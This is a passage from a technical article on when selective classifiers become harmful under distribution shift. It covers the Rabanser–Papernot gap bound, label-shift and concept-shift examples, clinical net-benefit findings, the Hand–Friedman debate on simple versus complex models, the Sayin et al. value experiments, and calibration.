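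One possible explanation is that some encoders barely respond to the corruption. If an encoder's output hardly changes as an image degrades, the classifier receives nearly the same input and will probably stay about as confident. In the satellite group, the correlation between how far an encoder's output moved and how confident the classifier was came to about −0.07, compared with −0.17 in the photograph group. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and one encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit it, because its outputs were stable but it made the fewest confident errors.

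The most severe corruptions are poor evidence about deployment. Level-5 cloud covers the whole image, so a human analyst would also make many mistakes. That makes the default path weaker, which lowers k. The milder levels are better evidence because a human analyst could still do the job.

### Confidence stops ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure ranking by comparing a classifier with an ideal version that makes the same predictions but gives every correct one a higher confidence than every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share *a* of all cases, the ideal version's accepted accuracy is 1 at any coverage *c* up to *a*, and *a*/*c* at higher coverage. The selective-classification gap, Δ(*c*), is the ideal accepted accuracy minus the actual one.

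Imagine that Model A would get 85% of requests right if it answered them all. At 60% coverage the ideal accepted accuracy is 100%, so A's gap is 3 points. New data then lower its overall accuracy to 75% and its accepted accuracy to 90%. The gap grows to 10 points, since the ideal is still 100%. A still has 750 correct answers, more than enough to fill the 600 places, but its confidence doesn't pick them out. As long as coverage is no higher than overall accuracy,

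V = c(1 − (1 + k)Δ(c))

so the classifier becomes harmful when the gap exceeds 1/(k + 1), or 9.1 points at k = 10. If the gap is above that limit at every coverage, the best threshold is one that rejects everything.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap measured on a test set by a sum of five terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

- ε_Bayes covers errors that even the best possible classifier would make, because the same input can belong to different classes.
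- ε_approx covers the extra errors of a model that falls short of the best possible classifier.
- ε_rank is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It compares the cases with the highest true chance of a correct answer with the cases that the classifier actually accepts.
- ε_stat is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test cases.
- ε_misc combines imperfect training with distribution shift.

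For the shift part of the last term, they take every function f in the model's class H, compare its average on training and test data, and use the largest difference:

ε_shift(c) ≤ max over f in H of |E_train[f] − E_test[f]|

A large difference in inputs therefore allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. The bound doesn't work for pure concept shift, where the inputs keep the same distribution and only their classes change. Every function of the input then has the same average before and after the shift, so the right-hand side is zero no matter how many answers have become wrong.

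The main inequality also needs a correction. For two classes, Rabanser and Papernot define ε_approx as the average of |η_h(x) − η(x)| over accepted cases, where η_h(x) is the chance that the prediction for x is right and η(x) is the chance that x belongs to class 1. These are equal whenever the classifier predicts class 1, so such cases add nothing to the term even when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier always predicts class 1 but every input has only a 30% chance of belonging to it, the gap at 30% coverage is 70 points, yet the Bayes term is 30 points and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero. Measuring how far η_h(x) falls short of the best achievable accuracy, max(η(x), 1 − η(x)), fixes this. The Bayes and approximation terms then add up to the error rate among accepted cases, which is never smaller than the gap. The list of terms is still a useful guide to possible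 causes of the gap, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments give more direct evidence about shift. In the simplest, they trained classifiers to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then sheared, rotated or moved the test points without changing their classes. They also used CIFAR-10C, which contains small photographs with 15 types of corruption such as blur, snow and compression, and Camelyon17, where the task is to find cancer in tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. As the shifts became stronger, accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below the ideal curve, and the cases that remained after rejecting low-confidence ones were no longer mainly easy.

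Lehmann and colleagues measured a similar effect using the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the gap between accepted accuracy and the ideal, averaged over all levels of coverage. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under level-3 cloud and 0.201 under level-5 cloud. On average, accepted accuracy fell from about 4 points below the ideal to about 19 or 20.

Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking. A classifier with accuracy a that ranks its predictions at random has an excess area of −a ln(a), which is 0.146 at 84% accuracy, 0.367 at 34% and 0.285 at 15%. The measured areas are roughly 26%, 51% and 71% of these values. Under heavy cloud, confidence still helped somewhat to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, but much less than on clean images.

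Lehmann and colleagues also found that rejecting the least confident 10% of images stopped improving accuracy as severity rose. This is a weak test when most predictions are wrong. If accuracy is 34%, rejecting a tenth of the cases can raise it only to 37.8%, even if every rejected prediction is wrong. Neither measure shows whether a small group of very confident predictions would still be accurate enough to accept.

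### Class proportions change

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction to a classifier's probabilities. Let π be the share of positives in the source data and π′ the share in the target data. If p is a calibrated source probability that a case is positive, the correct target probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If positives fall from 10% to 2% of cases, the odds of a positive fall from 1:9 to 1:49, so the classifier's odds for each case must be multiplied by 9/49, or about 0.184. A reported probability of 0.95, or odds of 19, becomes odds of 3.49, a probability of about 0.78. If a correct acceptance gains 1 and a wrong one loses k = 10, accepting this prediction now loses about 1.45 on average (0.78 gained minus 2.23 lost), whereas on the source data it gained 0.45.

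New thresholds can repair this completely when there are two classes, because the correction keeps cases in the same order of probability. A positive prediction now needs a reported probability of at least 0.982 to reach a true probability of 0.909. For a negative prediction, a reported probability of 0.90 is now really 0.98, so the team can accept negatives from a reported 0.648 upwards. The team therefore needs a separate threshold for each predicted class, because a single threshold of 0.982 would reject many negative predictions that are worth accepting.

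The problem can be hard to see in totals. The table shows an invented classifier applied to 10,000 cases before and after the change, with k = 10. The share of true positives it accepts stays the same, and so does the share of true negatives.

| Accepted predictions | Positives 10%: correct / wrong | Net gain | Positives 2%: correct / wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 800 / 40 | 400 | 160 / 44 | −280 |
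| Negative | 8,100 / 50 | 7,600 | 8,820 / 10 | 8,720 |
| All | 8,900 / 90 | 8,000 | 8,980 / 54 | 8,440 |

Value per case rises from 0.80 to 0.84 even though the positive predictions have become harmful. If the team rejected all of them, the value would be 0.87.

With more than two classes, the team multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its share of the target data to its share of the source data, then rescales the results to add up to one. The correction requires the new class proportions, which a team can sometimes estimate without labels. It also assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated for each class and that the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed.

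A model's net benefit can fall when the event it predicts becomes rarer, even if the model hasn't deteriorated. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* reports smaller net benefits in a later group of heart patients, a smaller share of whom died, but the models ranked in largely the same order. Net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have the event, so even a perfect model would have a lower net benefit in the later group.

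### The relation between inputs and classes changes

Concept shift can be harmful without changing the classifier's output. Suppose the routing company moves refund requests from its billing department to customer service. Model A's 582 correct answers included 50 that sent refund requests to billing. Those 50 are now wrong, so A has 532 correct answers and 68 errors, and its value is −0.148.

The requests look the same as before, and A gives the same answers with the same confidence. Monitoring inputs, coverage or confidence can't detect the change, so someone has to check the answers. A higher threshold will help only if refund requests already had low confidence. A rule that rejects every refund request works better, leaving 532 correct answers and 18 errors for a value of 0.352. Later, the company can retrain the model with the new labels.

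### A new class appears

Suppose 5% of requests concern a department that didn't exist when the company trained Model A. Every answer A gives to these requests is wrong. If A accepts 60% of them, the same share as for other requests, its value falls from 0.402 to 0.082, and it becomes harmful once they make up more than 6.3% of all requests. Changing the threshold helps only if A is less confident about these requests than about the ones it answers correctly.

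A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector leaves the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, and a detector can also reject correct predictions. They recommend judging a rejection rule by the accuracy of the predictions that remain, whether the errors come from familiar inputs, changed inputs or new classes.

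Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested how a network security classifier handles a new class of attack. VX-One is a small neural network that scores whether a network connection is an attack and tries to name the type. On a random split of one dataset, CIC-IDS2017, its AUROC was almost 1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless connection, so 0.5 means random ranking. When Santillana instead split the data by day, the test data included a family of attacks that was absent from training. AUROC fell to 0.73, and expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40. The other methods in the paper had the same calibration problem. For XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, any threshold that caught 95% of attacks also flagged essentially all harmless traffic.

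A classifier can still correctly label an unfamiliar attack "attack", but every specific name on its list is wrong. The new family also changes what attacks look like, so the label-shift correction doesn't apply even to the simpler question of whether a connection is an attack. Santillana also tested leaving out one family of attacks at a time. The network detected all nine missing families in one dataset, but in CIC-IDS2017 it did worse than chance at ranking reconnaissance attacks above harmless connections, so raising its threshold would remove those attacks before it removed harmless connections. A threshold chosen on one dataset also worked poorly on another.

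### When a clinical model is worse than no model

Medical researchers have studied how much miscalibration it takes to make a model harmful. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is below that of treating everyone or treating no one. They simulated 500,000 patients in each setting and distorted the correct risks. The relation between the reported risk R and the true risk is

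logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(R)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Correct risks have a = 0 and b = 1. With b = 1, a negative a means that the model overestimates risk and a positive a means that it underestimates it. The earlier fall in positives from 10% to 2% is an example of overestimation, with a = log(9/49) = −1.69.

A slope b below 1 means that the reported risks are too extreme, as happens when a model overfits its training data. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a reported risk of 0.95 is really a risk of 0.81. A slope above 1 means that the reported risks are too close to the average. With a = 0 and b = 2, a reported risk of 0.80 is really a risk of 0.94. None of these distortions changes the order of the patients by risk, so they affect calibration but not discrimination.

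Van Calster and Vickers found that every type of miscalibration reduced net benefit, but not every type caused harm:

| Miscalibration | When it can be harmful |
|---|---|
| Overestimated risks | At thresholds above the event rate, compared with treating no one |
| Underestimated risks | At thresholds below the event rate, compared with treating everyone |
| Risks too extreme | In both situations |
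| Risks too close to average | Never |

The last type is safe because, when the threshold is above the event rate, any patient whose reported risk exceeds the threshold has an even higher true risk. When errors are costly, the threshold for acting on a prediction is usually well above the event rate. At k = 10 it is 90.9%, so overestimation is the main danger, while underestimation mostly loses some of the value. The damage was smaller for models with good discrimination and for thresholds near the event rate.

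Van Calster and Vickers also tested a real model, built from data on 150 Norwegian patients with testicular cancer. It predicted whether the lymph nodes remaining after chemotherapy contained only benign tissue, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. They then applied it to 315 patients in Indiana. Of these patients, 27% had only benign tissue in the nodes, compared with 52% in Norway. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the slope b was 0.53.

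At thresholds from 0.65 to 0.90, which correspond to cost ratios from about 1.9 to 9, using the model to decide who could skip surgery would have been worse than operating on everyone. A change in class proportions alone would have altered a and left b at 1, so there must have been another cause. The model may have overfitted its small training set, or the predictors may have been related differently to benign tissue in Indiana. Recalibration removed the harm, but Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated and evaluated the model on the same patients, which makes recalibration look more effective than it would on new patients.

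Other clinical models have failed in the same way. Van Calster and Vickers describe a test of a Framingham score for ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in British general practice, where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. The score overestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. In another study they describe, 40.7% of men referred for a prostate biopsy had cancer. One risk calculator underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below that rate, while another overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above it.

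In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a Framingham model for high blood pressure ranked Norwegian participants about as well as newly developed models, but it overestimated their risks, and its net benefit was negative at high thresholds. A simple recalibration that preserved its discrimination brought it close to the best of the new models. This kind of failure is easier to repair because the model's ranking still held in the new country.

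Harm is also hard to measure at high thresholds. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model*, a 2026 study of failing intravenous catheters, found a positive net benefit over a broad range of thresholds. In patients from outside the development data, net benefit fell below zero at the highest thresholds, but the confidence intervals there were wide. Few patients have a predicted risk above a very high threshold, so even a large validation study may include only a few of the cases that determine whether the model is harmful.

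## Choosing between simple and complex models

A team that expects distribution shift might prefer a simple model, reasoning that it has learned fewer details that could change. Hand (2006) defended this view in detail in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, arguing that complex models get most of their advantage from minor features of the training data, which are the least likely to last.

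Hand's argument starts from diminishing returns. If several inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the quantity being predicted, and 0.5 with each other, his formula for linear regression gives the share of variance that d inputs explain as 0.25d / (1 + 0.5(d − 1)). One input explains 25%, two explain 33%, and three explain 37.5%. The total can never exceed 50%, because each new input largely repeats the others. Hand thinks that adding flexibility to a classifier usually brings shrinking gains too.

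To check this, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which dates from 1936, with the best published result he could find on each of ten randomly selected datasets. With two classes, LDA computes a weighted sum of the inputs and picks a class according to whether the sum is above a cutoff. Hand measured how much each method improved on always guessing the most common class, and LDA achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement.

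The remaining improvement comes from finer detail, which can change when a bank advertises to new customers or a hospital starts admitting different patients. Even the class definitions can change, for instance if a lender decides that "default" means four months of missed payments instead of three. This differs from overfitting because the complex model may have learned real patterns that later disappear.

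Hand also warns about wrong labels in the training data, which do more damage when errors have unequal costs. If 2% of each class carry the wrong label, a model that learns those labels perfectly will never give odds above 49 to 1, and will give about 8.3 to 1 when the true odds are 10 to 1. A team unaware of the mistakes will reject some predictions worth accepting at k = 10, and will reject every prediction at k = 49 or more. Hand prefers simpler models here because the wrong labels obscure the fine detail that a complex model would need to estimate.

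Hand mentioned an exception to his argument. If only the mix of inputs changes, a model that includes every relevant input and can represent their true relation to the classes will stay correct, while a simple model might not. Suppose the risk of default falls steeply as income rises to £30,000 and then levels off. A straight line fitted mainly to poorer applicants will predict that risk keeps falling, and will become badly wrong if the bank attracts richer ones. A flexible model could learn the bend, given enough richer applicants in the training data. Hand doubted that anyone could be confident of meeting the conditions for this exception.

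### The loan study

Hand's main evidence about shift comes from 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured loans from a major British bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The bank had 17 inputs for each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad. Hand trained LDA and a decision tree, which sorts customers through a series of questions about the inputs. He used every second customer among the first 5,000 for training, then tested both models on the alternate customers up to the 60,000th without updating them.

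He weighted each type of error in inverse proportion to the size of the class, so misclassifying a bad customer counted about 10.3 times as much as misclassifying a good one. The tree had a lower weighted error at first, but its advantage faded, noticeably from around the 40,000th customer.

The bank couldn't have used the tree for most of that useful life, because it couldn't be certain a customer was good until the 24 months were over. It took on about 1,560 customers a month on average, so it would have had complete labels for the first 5,000 at around the 42,500th customer. Hand puts this point at roughly the 40,000th. The tree's advantage was already disappearing by the time the bank could have launched it.

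The study covers one bank and one pair of models. The tree stopped outperforming the other model but didn't become clearly worse than it. Both models had to classify every customer, so the results don't show what would have happened if the bank had sent uncertain cases to a person.

Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, reports similar delays in the credit industry. When a lender starts using a model, the oldest training data are commonly three years old, and the model may then stay in use for three years or more. Gayler agrees that a tree fits better than LDA but gets worse faster, and suggests fitting LDA first and then training a tree to predict the remaining errors. Gayler says this limits the deterioration because LDA does most of the predicting. That will be true only if the tree's corrections stay small.

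### The replies to Hand

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepts that shift is a serious and neglected problem, but denies that older methods are safer. Almost all modern methods have adjustable regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With the most regularisation, a model makes the same prediction for everyone, and with the least, it fits the finest details of the data. Older methods such as LDA have a roughly fixed amount, which may be too much or too little for a given shift. When there are more inputs than training cases, plain LDA and logistic regression fail completely, while newer methods can be regularised further. Friedman therefore recommends keeping the modern method and regularising it more than tests on the source data suggest, since those tests can't detect the coming shift.

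He also objects to measuring progress relative to the error rate of guessing. On one of Hand's ten datasets, guessing is wrong 76% of the time, LDA 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. LDA achieves 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing but makes nearly six times as many errors as that method. Friedman points out that if a program for reading zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

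Friedman's way of counting is more relevant than Hand's when errors are costly. If both classifiers answer every case, LDA has a value of 0.087 at k = 10 and the best method has 0.846. LDA becomes harmful above k = 11, while the best method remains useful up to k = 70. Hand's percentage makes the two look similar because it measures improvement over guessing, whereas a classifier's value is measured against the default path, which is usually much better than a guess.

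Friedman also points out that a classifier can minimise errors just by giving the right class the highest probability, even if the probability itself is far off. This matters even more for selective classifiers, which need accurate probabilities, or at least ones that rank cases correctly, to decide which cases to accept. Flexible methods may estimate these probabilities better even where their error rates are no lower. Hand's comparison can't test this because it used only error rates.

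Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, largely agrees with Hand. In 1993, he found that one-level trees, which use a single input, achieved most of the accuracy of C4.5, then a leading tree method. He advises starting with the simplest rule and adding complexity only if it proves inadequate. But returns don't always diminish as complexity increases. In four of the 15 datasets in his own table, the second level of a tree added more accuracy than the first. On one of these, accuracy rose from 52.2% for guessing to 66.1% with one level and 86.9% with two.

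Holte also argues that a team can prepare for some changes in advance. A cost curve plots a classifier's expected cost against a single number that combines the error costs with the class proportions. On a dataset of Japanese credit applicants, C4.5's tree has the lower expected cost when this number is below about 0.45, and the one-level tree has the lower expected cost above it. A team can therefore compare two models without knowing the future costs or class proportions. Holte acknowledges that the method doesn't cover changes within a class. It also assumes that the classifier labels every case.

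Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepts the point about regularisation but says that if you can't tell how much regularisation a shift calls for, you have no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to beat an old one. This claim is weaker than his original one because it gives no reason to expect the old method to win either. He adds that examples can't settle the matter, because whenever someone shows a simple model beating a complex one under a known shift, a critic can build a more elaborate model that allows for that shift, although a real team doesn't know which shift is coming.

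Hand says that in many contexts he wouldn't put much trust in a tenfold reduction in error from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight shift could make it irrelevant. Suppose k is 1,000. Without rejection, the two error rates give values of −0.001 and 0.90, so only the classifier with the lower error rate is worth using. If a shift then adds 0.1 percentage points of error to both, the values fall to −1.00 and −0.10, and neither classifier is worth using, although the second is still better.

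### Sayin and colleagues' experiments

Sayin and colleagues compared simple and complex text classifiers by value. Their main test used Amazon reviews of electronics, DVDs, books and kitchen products. The models learned from reviews of one product type and then judged whether reviews of another were favourable. Each product type had 2,000 training reviews, 200 validation reviews and between 3,386 and 5,745 test reviews.

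The simplest model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of word scores into a probability. Two ordinary neural networks, with one and four hidden layers, used the same word scores. The fourth model was multi-task tri-training, a neural method designed to carry learning from one domain to another. It was the best performer on a public leaderboard for this task. The researchers later added three large pretrained language models: T5 (220 million parameters), SieBERT (355 million) and GPT-3. They accepted a prediction when its confidence was at least k/(k + 1).

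The table gives the results for electronics. Its last column uses temperature scaling, which the paper reports only for the first four models.

| Model | Accuracy | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 4 | Value at k = 10 | k = 10 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.524 | 0.162 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.749 | 0.497 | 0.180 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
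| Network, four hidden layers | 0.735 | 0.470 | −0.143 | −1.060 | 0 |
| Multi-task tri-training | 0.808 | 0.616 | 0.148 | −0.580 | 0 |
| T5 | 0.784 | 0.568 | −0.080 | −1.376 | – |
| SieBERT | 0.842 | 0.685 | 0.217 | −0.705 | – |
| GPT-3 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.322 | 0.051 | – |

The multi-task model was more accurate than logistic regression, but at k = 10 it was harmful, with a value of −0.58, while logistic regression was slightly useful. To score that low, the multi-task model must have been wrong with a confidence above 0.909 on at least 5.8% of all reviews. Temperature scaling raised its value to exactly zero, almost certainly because the model no longer accepted any predictions. Logistic regression's value tripled to 0.098 after scaling.

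The other products gave similar results. At k = 10, before scaling, logistic regression's value was between 0.015 and 0.027 for books and DVDs and 0.034 for kitchen products. The multi-task model scored −1.215, −1.166 and −0.384 on books, DVDs and kitchen products, and the four-layer network, T5 and SieBERT were also harmful on all three. GPT-3 was never harmful, scoring 0.004 on books, 0.089 on DVDs and 0.251 on kitchen products. After temperature scaling, logistic regression had the highest value of the four smaller models at k = 10 in all four domains, though its value on books was only 0.001.

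The reported accuracies of the one-layer and four-layer networks change slightly after temperature scaling. Scaling can't change accuracy, so the before and after figures probably come from separate training runs. The accuracies of logistic regression and the multi-task model stay the same, so this doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

Sayin and colleagues also tested models without a change of domain. On a set of tweets, two neural systems for detecting hate speech had values of 0.217 and −1.499 at k = 10. Temperature scaling left the first almost unchanged and raised the second, which had been overconfident, to zero. Four neural networks for detecting clickbait were underconfident, so they rejected many predictions worth accepting. Their values at k = 10 were no more than 0.015, and scaling raised three of them to about 0.33 and the fourth to 0.115.

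In a further experiment, Sayin and colleagues gave the two types of error different costs. They ranked the models by cost-sensitive error, which adds up the cost of all errors but allows no rejection, and compared the result with value. On electronics, with a false negative ten times as costly as a false positive, the multi-task model ranked first by cost-sensitive error, but its value was −0.245, compared with 0.282 for logistic regression. If these values include the extra factor of 1 − ρ in the paper's formula, their sizes are wrong but their signs are right.

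### Whether complexity made the shift worse

Sayin and colleagues hypothesize that complexity and out-of-distribution use can make a model's quality fall quickly as errors become more costly. They report some support for this and ask for more studies. Their experiments show that a more accurate model can be worth less, but not that shift harms complex models more than simple ones.

To show that, you would need to compare how much value each model lost between the kind of product it was trained on and a different kind. The paper reports only one of these figures per model. The multi-task model's −0.58 might reflect a large loss, or the model might have been nearly as overconfident before the products changed. The hate-speech system's value of −1.499 shows that a model can be very harmful at k = 10 without any change of domain.

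T5's result is even harder to interpret. A model that accepts every review and is right on 78.4% of them scores 0.784 − 10 × 0.216 = −1.376 at k = 10, which is exactly T5's score. T5's scores on the other three products match this calculation to within 0.005. T5 therefore rejected almost nothing, either because it was nearly always more than 90.9% confident or because the experiment didn't extract a usable confidence from it. SieBERT also came close to accepting everything, since it scored −0.705 on electronics and would have scored −0.738 by accepting every review. Temperature scaling might have helped these models a great deal, but the paper gives no scaled results for them.

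The result for GPT-3, the largest of the seven models, contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. Sayin and colleagues assume that the three pretrained models were working in distribution, because their training data included so much text that little in the reviews would be new. But they fine-tuned GPT-3 on one type of product and tested it on the other three, so it faced the same change of task data as the small models. T5 had been trained to classify sentiment in film reviews, not product reviews. GPT-3 may have held up because pretraining can improve calibration, in which case its size alone wouldn't explain the result.

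The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-3. The paper describes the review task as having three classes (positive, negative and neutral), but GPT-3 was given only two to choose from, so it would have misclassified any neutral review, whatever its confidence.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from comparing the two ordinary networks. They used the same inputs and had similar accuracy, but at k = 10 the one-layer network's value was between −0.013 and 0.062 in the four domains, while the four-layer network's was between −1.06 and −0.685. Depth seems to have made this kind of network much more overconfident. It is still unknown whether the change of product contributed.

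### Does the more accurate model stay more accurate?

Researchers have tested far more models for accuracy than for value. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and measured each one's accuracy on source and target data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, with both on a suitably stretched scale, the models usually fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of the dataset, source accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in target accuracy.

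Models generally lost accuracy on the target data, but those that were more accurate on the source data usually remained so. Logistic regression, nearest-neighbour and other old methods fell on the same line as deep networks when target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy. Changing a model's size, regularisation or amount of training data only moved it along the line. If Hand's argument held generally, complex models would tend to fall below the line, since they would lose more accuracy than their source accuracy predicted. An advantage could still shrink, as in his loan study, if the line had a shallow slope, because the models' accuracies would then differ less on the target data.

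Source accuracy does not always predict target accuracy. On the Camelyon17 cancer slides, models with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50% to 95% on the target data. Source accuracy gave no useful guidance there, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not help. The relationship also failed under some artificial corruptions, such as random noise added to images. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the line relating source to target accuracy was different for pretrained models and models trained from scratch, but for satellite images it was the same.

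In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels, combined with inputs unrelated to the class, can make models with higher source accuracy less accurate on target data. They proved this for linear classifiers, so using a simple linear model doesn't guarantee protection against the problem.

### Evidence from tables of data

Hand was mainly concerned with tabular data, such as bank and hospital records, where the evidence is more mixed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that credit researchers have compared many classifiers, with one study testing 41 on eight datasets, but have studied shift much less. In one comparison it cites, gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was generally preferable to deep learning.

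Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, loan repayment and diabetes. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. This figure pools all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both settings, so it could be high even if the best model on the source data were often not the best on the target data. Source accuracy and the change in class proportions together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

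TableShift found that no method consistently beat ordinary gradient boosting. Methods designed to resist shift reduced the gap between source and target accuracy, but tended to do so by lowering source accuracy, without improving target accuracy, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a model. TableShift also can't settle the dispute between Hand and Friedman, because its 19 methods don't include logistic regression or LDA.

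*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models, including linear and logistic regression, on 142 datasets. In some datasets, the test cases came from a later period than the training data, and in others they came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The most complex models were tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then take a new training set as input without adjusting their parameters. They did best on small datasets that were split randomly into training and test sets. Tuned decision-tree methods and neural networks beat them on new groups and on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. After the analysis controlled for dataset size, testing on a later period did not significantly change the foundation models' ranking.

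These results show that the best kind of model depends on the kind of shift. In two of the grouped datasets, a random split would have drastically changed the ranking of the models. The results don't favour simple models, since the models that did best on new groups were complex.

The effects of training choices can also be mistaken for effects of model complexity. In an earlier study, retrieval-based networks, which predict from similar training cases, did worse than trees and simpler networks on data from later periods. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, traced much of the problem to the choice of validation set. The earlier study had used the most recent data before the test period for validation, so the models never trained on it. When Cai and Ye instead chose validation cases at random from the whole period before the test, the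 models could train on recent cases too. The retrieval-based networks improved most, and the ranking of the models moved closer to the usual one. The test data still came from a later period, so this result doesn't justify choosing test cases at random.

Two smaller studies match Hand's prediction better. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) predicts school admissions, where a student with a slightly better tiebreaker number should rank ahead of an otherwise identical one. Logistic regression always follows this rule because it gives the tiebreaker a fixed weight, while decision trees often give both students the same score. When the distribution of grades shifted, logistic regression's results held up while other methods became brittle. Logistic regression had this advantage because its structure suited the admissions rules, and a simple model with a different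 structure would not have had it.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) predicts a numerical outcome from gene activity in human cells and measures performance by R², which is zero for a model no better than always predicting the average and negative for a worse one. In one check under the original conditions, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.081 and a regularised linear model scored 0.051. At a later time point, the forest fell to −0.118 and the linear model to 0.006. The more complex forest was then worse than always predicting the average, but the simpler linear model was barely better than that baseline.

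### Why accuracy doesn't settle the choice

Even a perfect linear relationship between source and target accuracy would not establish that a model is valuable, because the most accurate model can still be harmful. TableShift's tuned baseline for hospital readmission lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy. At k = 10, a loss of that size would lower the value of a classifier that always answers by 0.65.

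When models can reject inputs, the more accurate model may also have a lower value. For all four types of product, SieBERT was more accurate than GPT-3 but had a lower value at k = 10. Accuracy-on-the-line studies don't measure the quality of a model's confidence, and *Beyond IID* scores two-class models by AUROC, which doesn't depend on calibration.

Accuracy is also a weak guide to how well a model detects new classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 image classifiers could tell familiar images from out-of-distribution ones. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard network, then declined very slightly. A team choosing between two good models can't assume that the more accurate one will be better at rejecting out-of-distribution inputs.

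### A rule for choosing

Since neither simple nor complex models are reliably safer, a team should always include a simple baseline, such as logistic regression, and compare the models' values over the whole plausible range of k. The table shows this comparison for the electronics reviews that Sayin and colleagues used. The first two models have temperature scaling, but GPT-3 doesn't.

| Cost ratio k | Multi-task tri-training | Logistic regression | GPT-3 |
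|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.524 | 0.641 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.362 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.322 |
| 8 | 0.112 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.051 |

If only the first two models are available, the multi-task model is better at k = 1 and 2, and logistic regression is better from 4 to 10. A team that knows only that k is between 1 and 10 gives up at most 0.092 at these values of k by choosing logistic regression, and at most 0.098 by choosing the multi-task model, so it would have to decide which end of the range is more likely. A team that compared only accuracy would choose the multi-task model whatever the value of k.

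GPT-3 is better than both up to k = 8, but it costs more to run. Sayin and colleagues paid $43.89 to test it on the other product types, or about $0.0008 per review if they used the full test sets. At k = 8, it beats logistic regression by 0.008 units. Assuming logistic regression costs almost nothing to run, the fee outweighs that advantage if a correct answer saves less than about 10 cents.

Friedman's reply suggests adding a more heavily regularised version of the complex model to the comparison. If this version does better than the original on cases from the new conditions, the original had probably learned details that no longer hold, and the team can fix that without giving up the complex method. If the simple baseline still has the highest value across the plausible range, the team should use it. If every model has a negative value somewhere in that range, the team should consider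 keeping the default path until it has a better estimate of k.

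## Choosing models whose confidence stays reliable, and recalibrating them

A classifier does harm when it is overconfident about the cases it accepts. A team that expects distribution shift therefore needs a model whose confidence stays reliable on new data, or a way to correct that confidence. A correction can prevent harm without making a model useful. In Sayin and colleagues' review experiments, temperature scaling raised the value of two harmful networks to zero, apparently by making them reject every review.

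### From overconfident networks to better-calibrated ones

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In further tests, calibration error grew with both depth and width.

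The training objective may explain this. Once a network classifies almost every training case correctly, it can still reduce its training cross-entropy by becoming more confident, and a larger network can do this to a greater extent. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test images. Guo and colleagues also varied weight decay, a kind of regularisation that penalises large parameter values, and found that calibration kept improving well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits Friedman's advice to regularise more than is best for source accuracy, although these tests didn't involve any shift.

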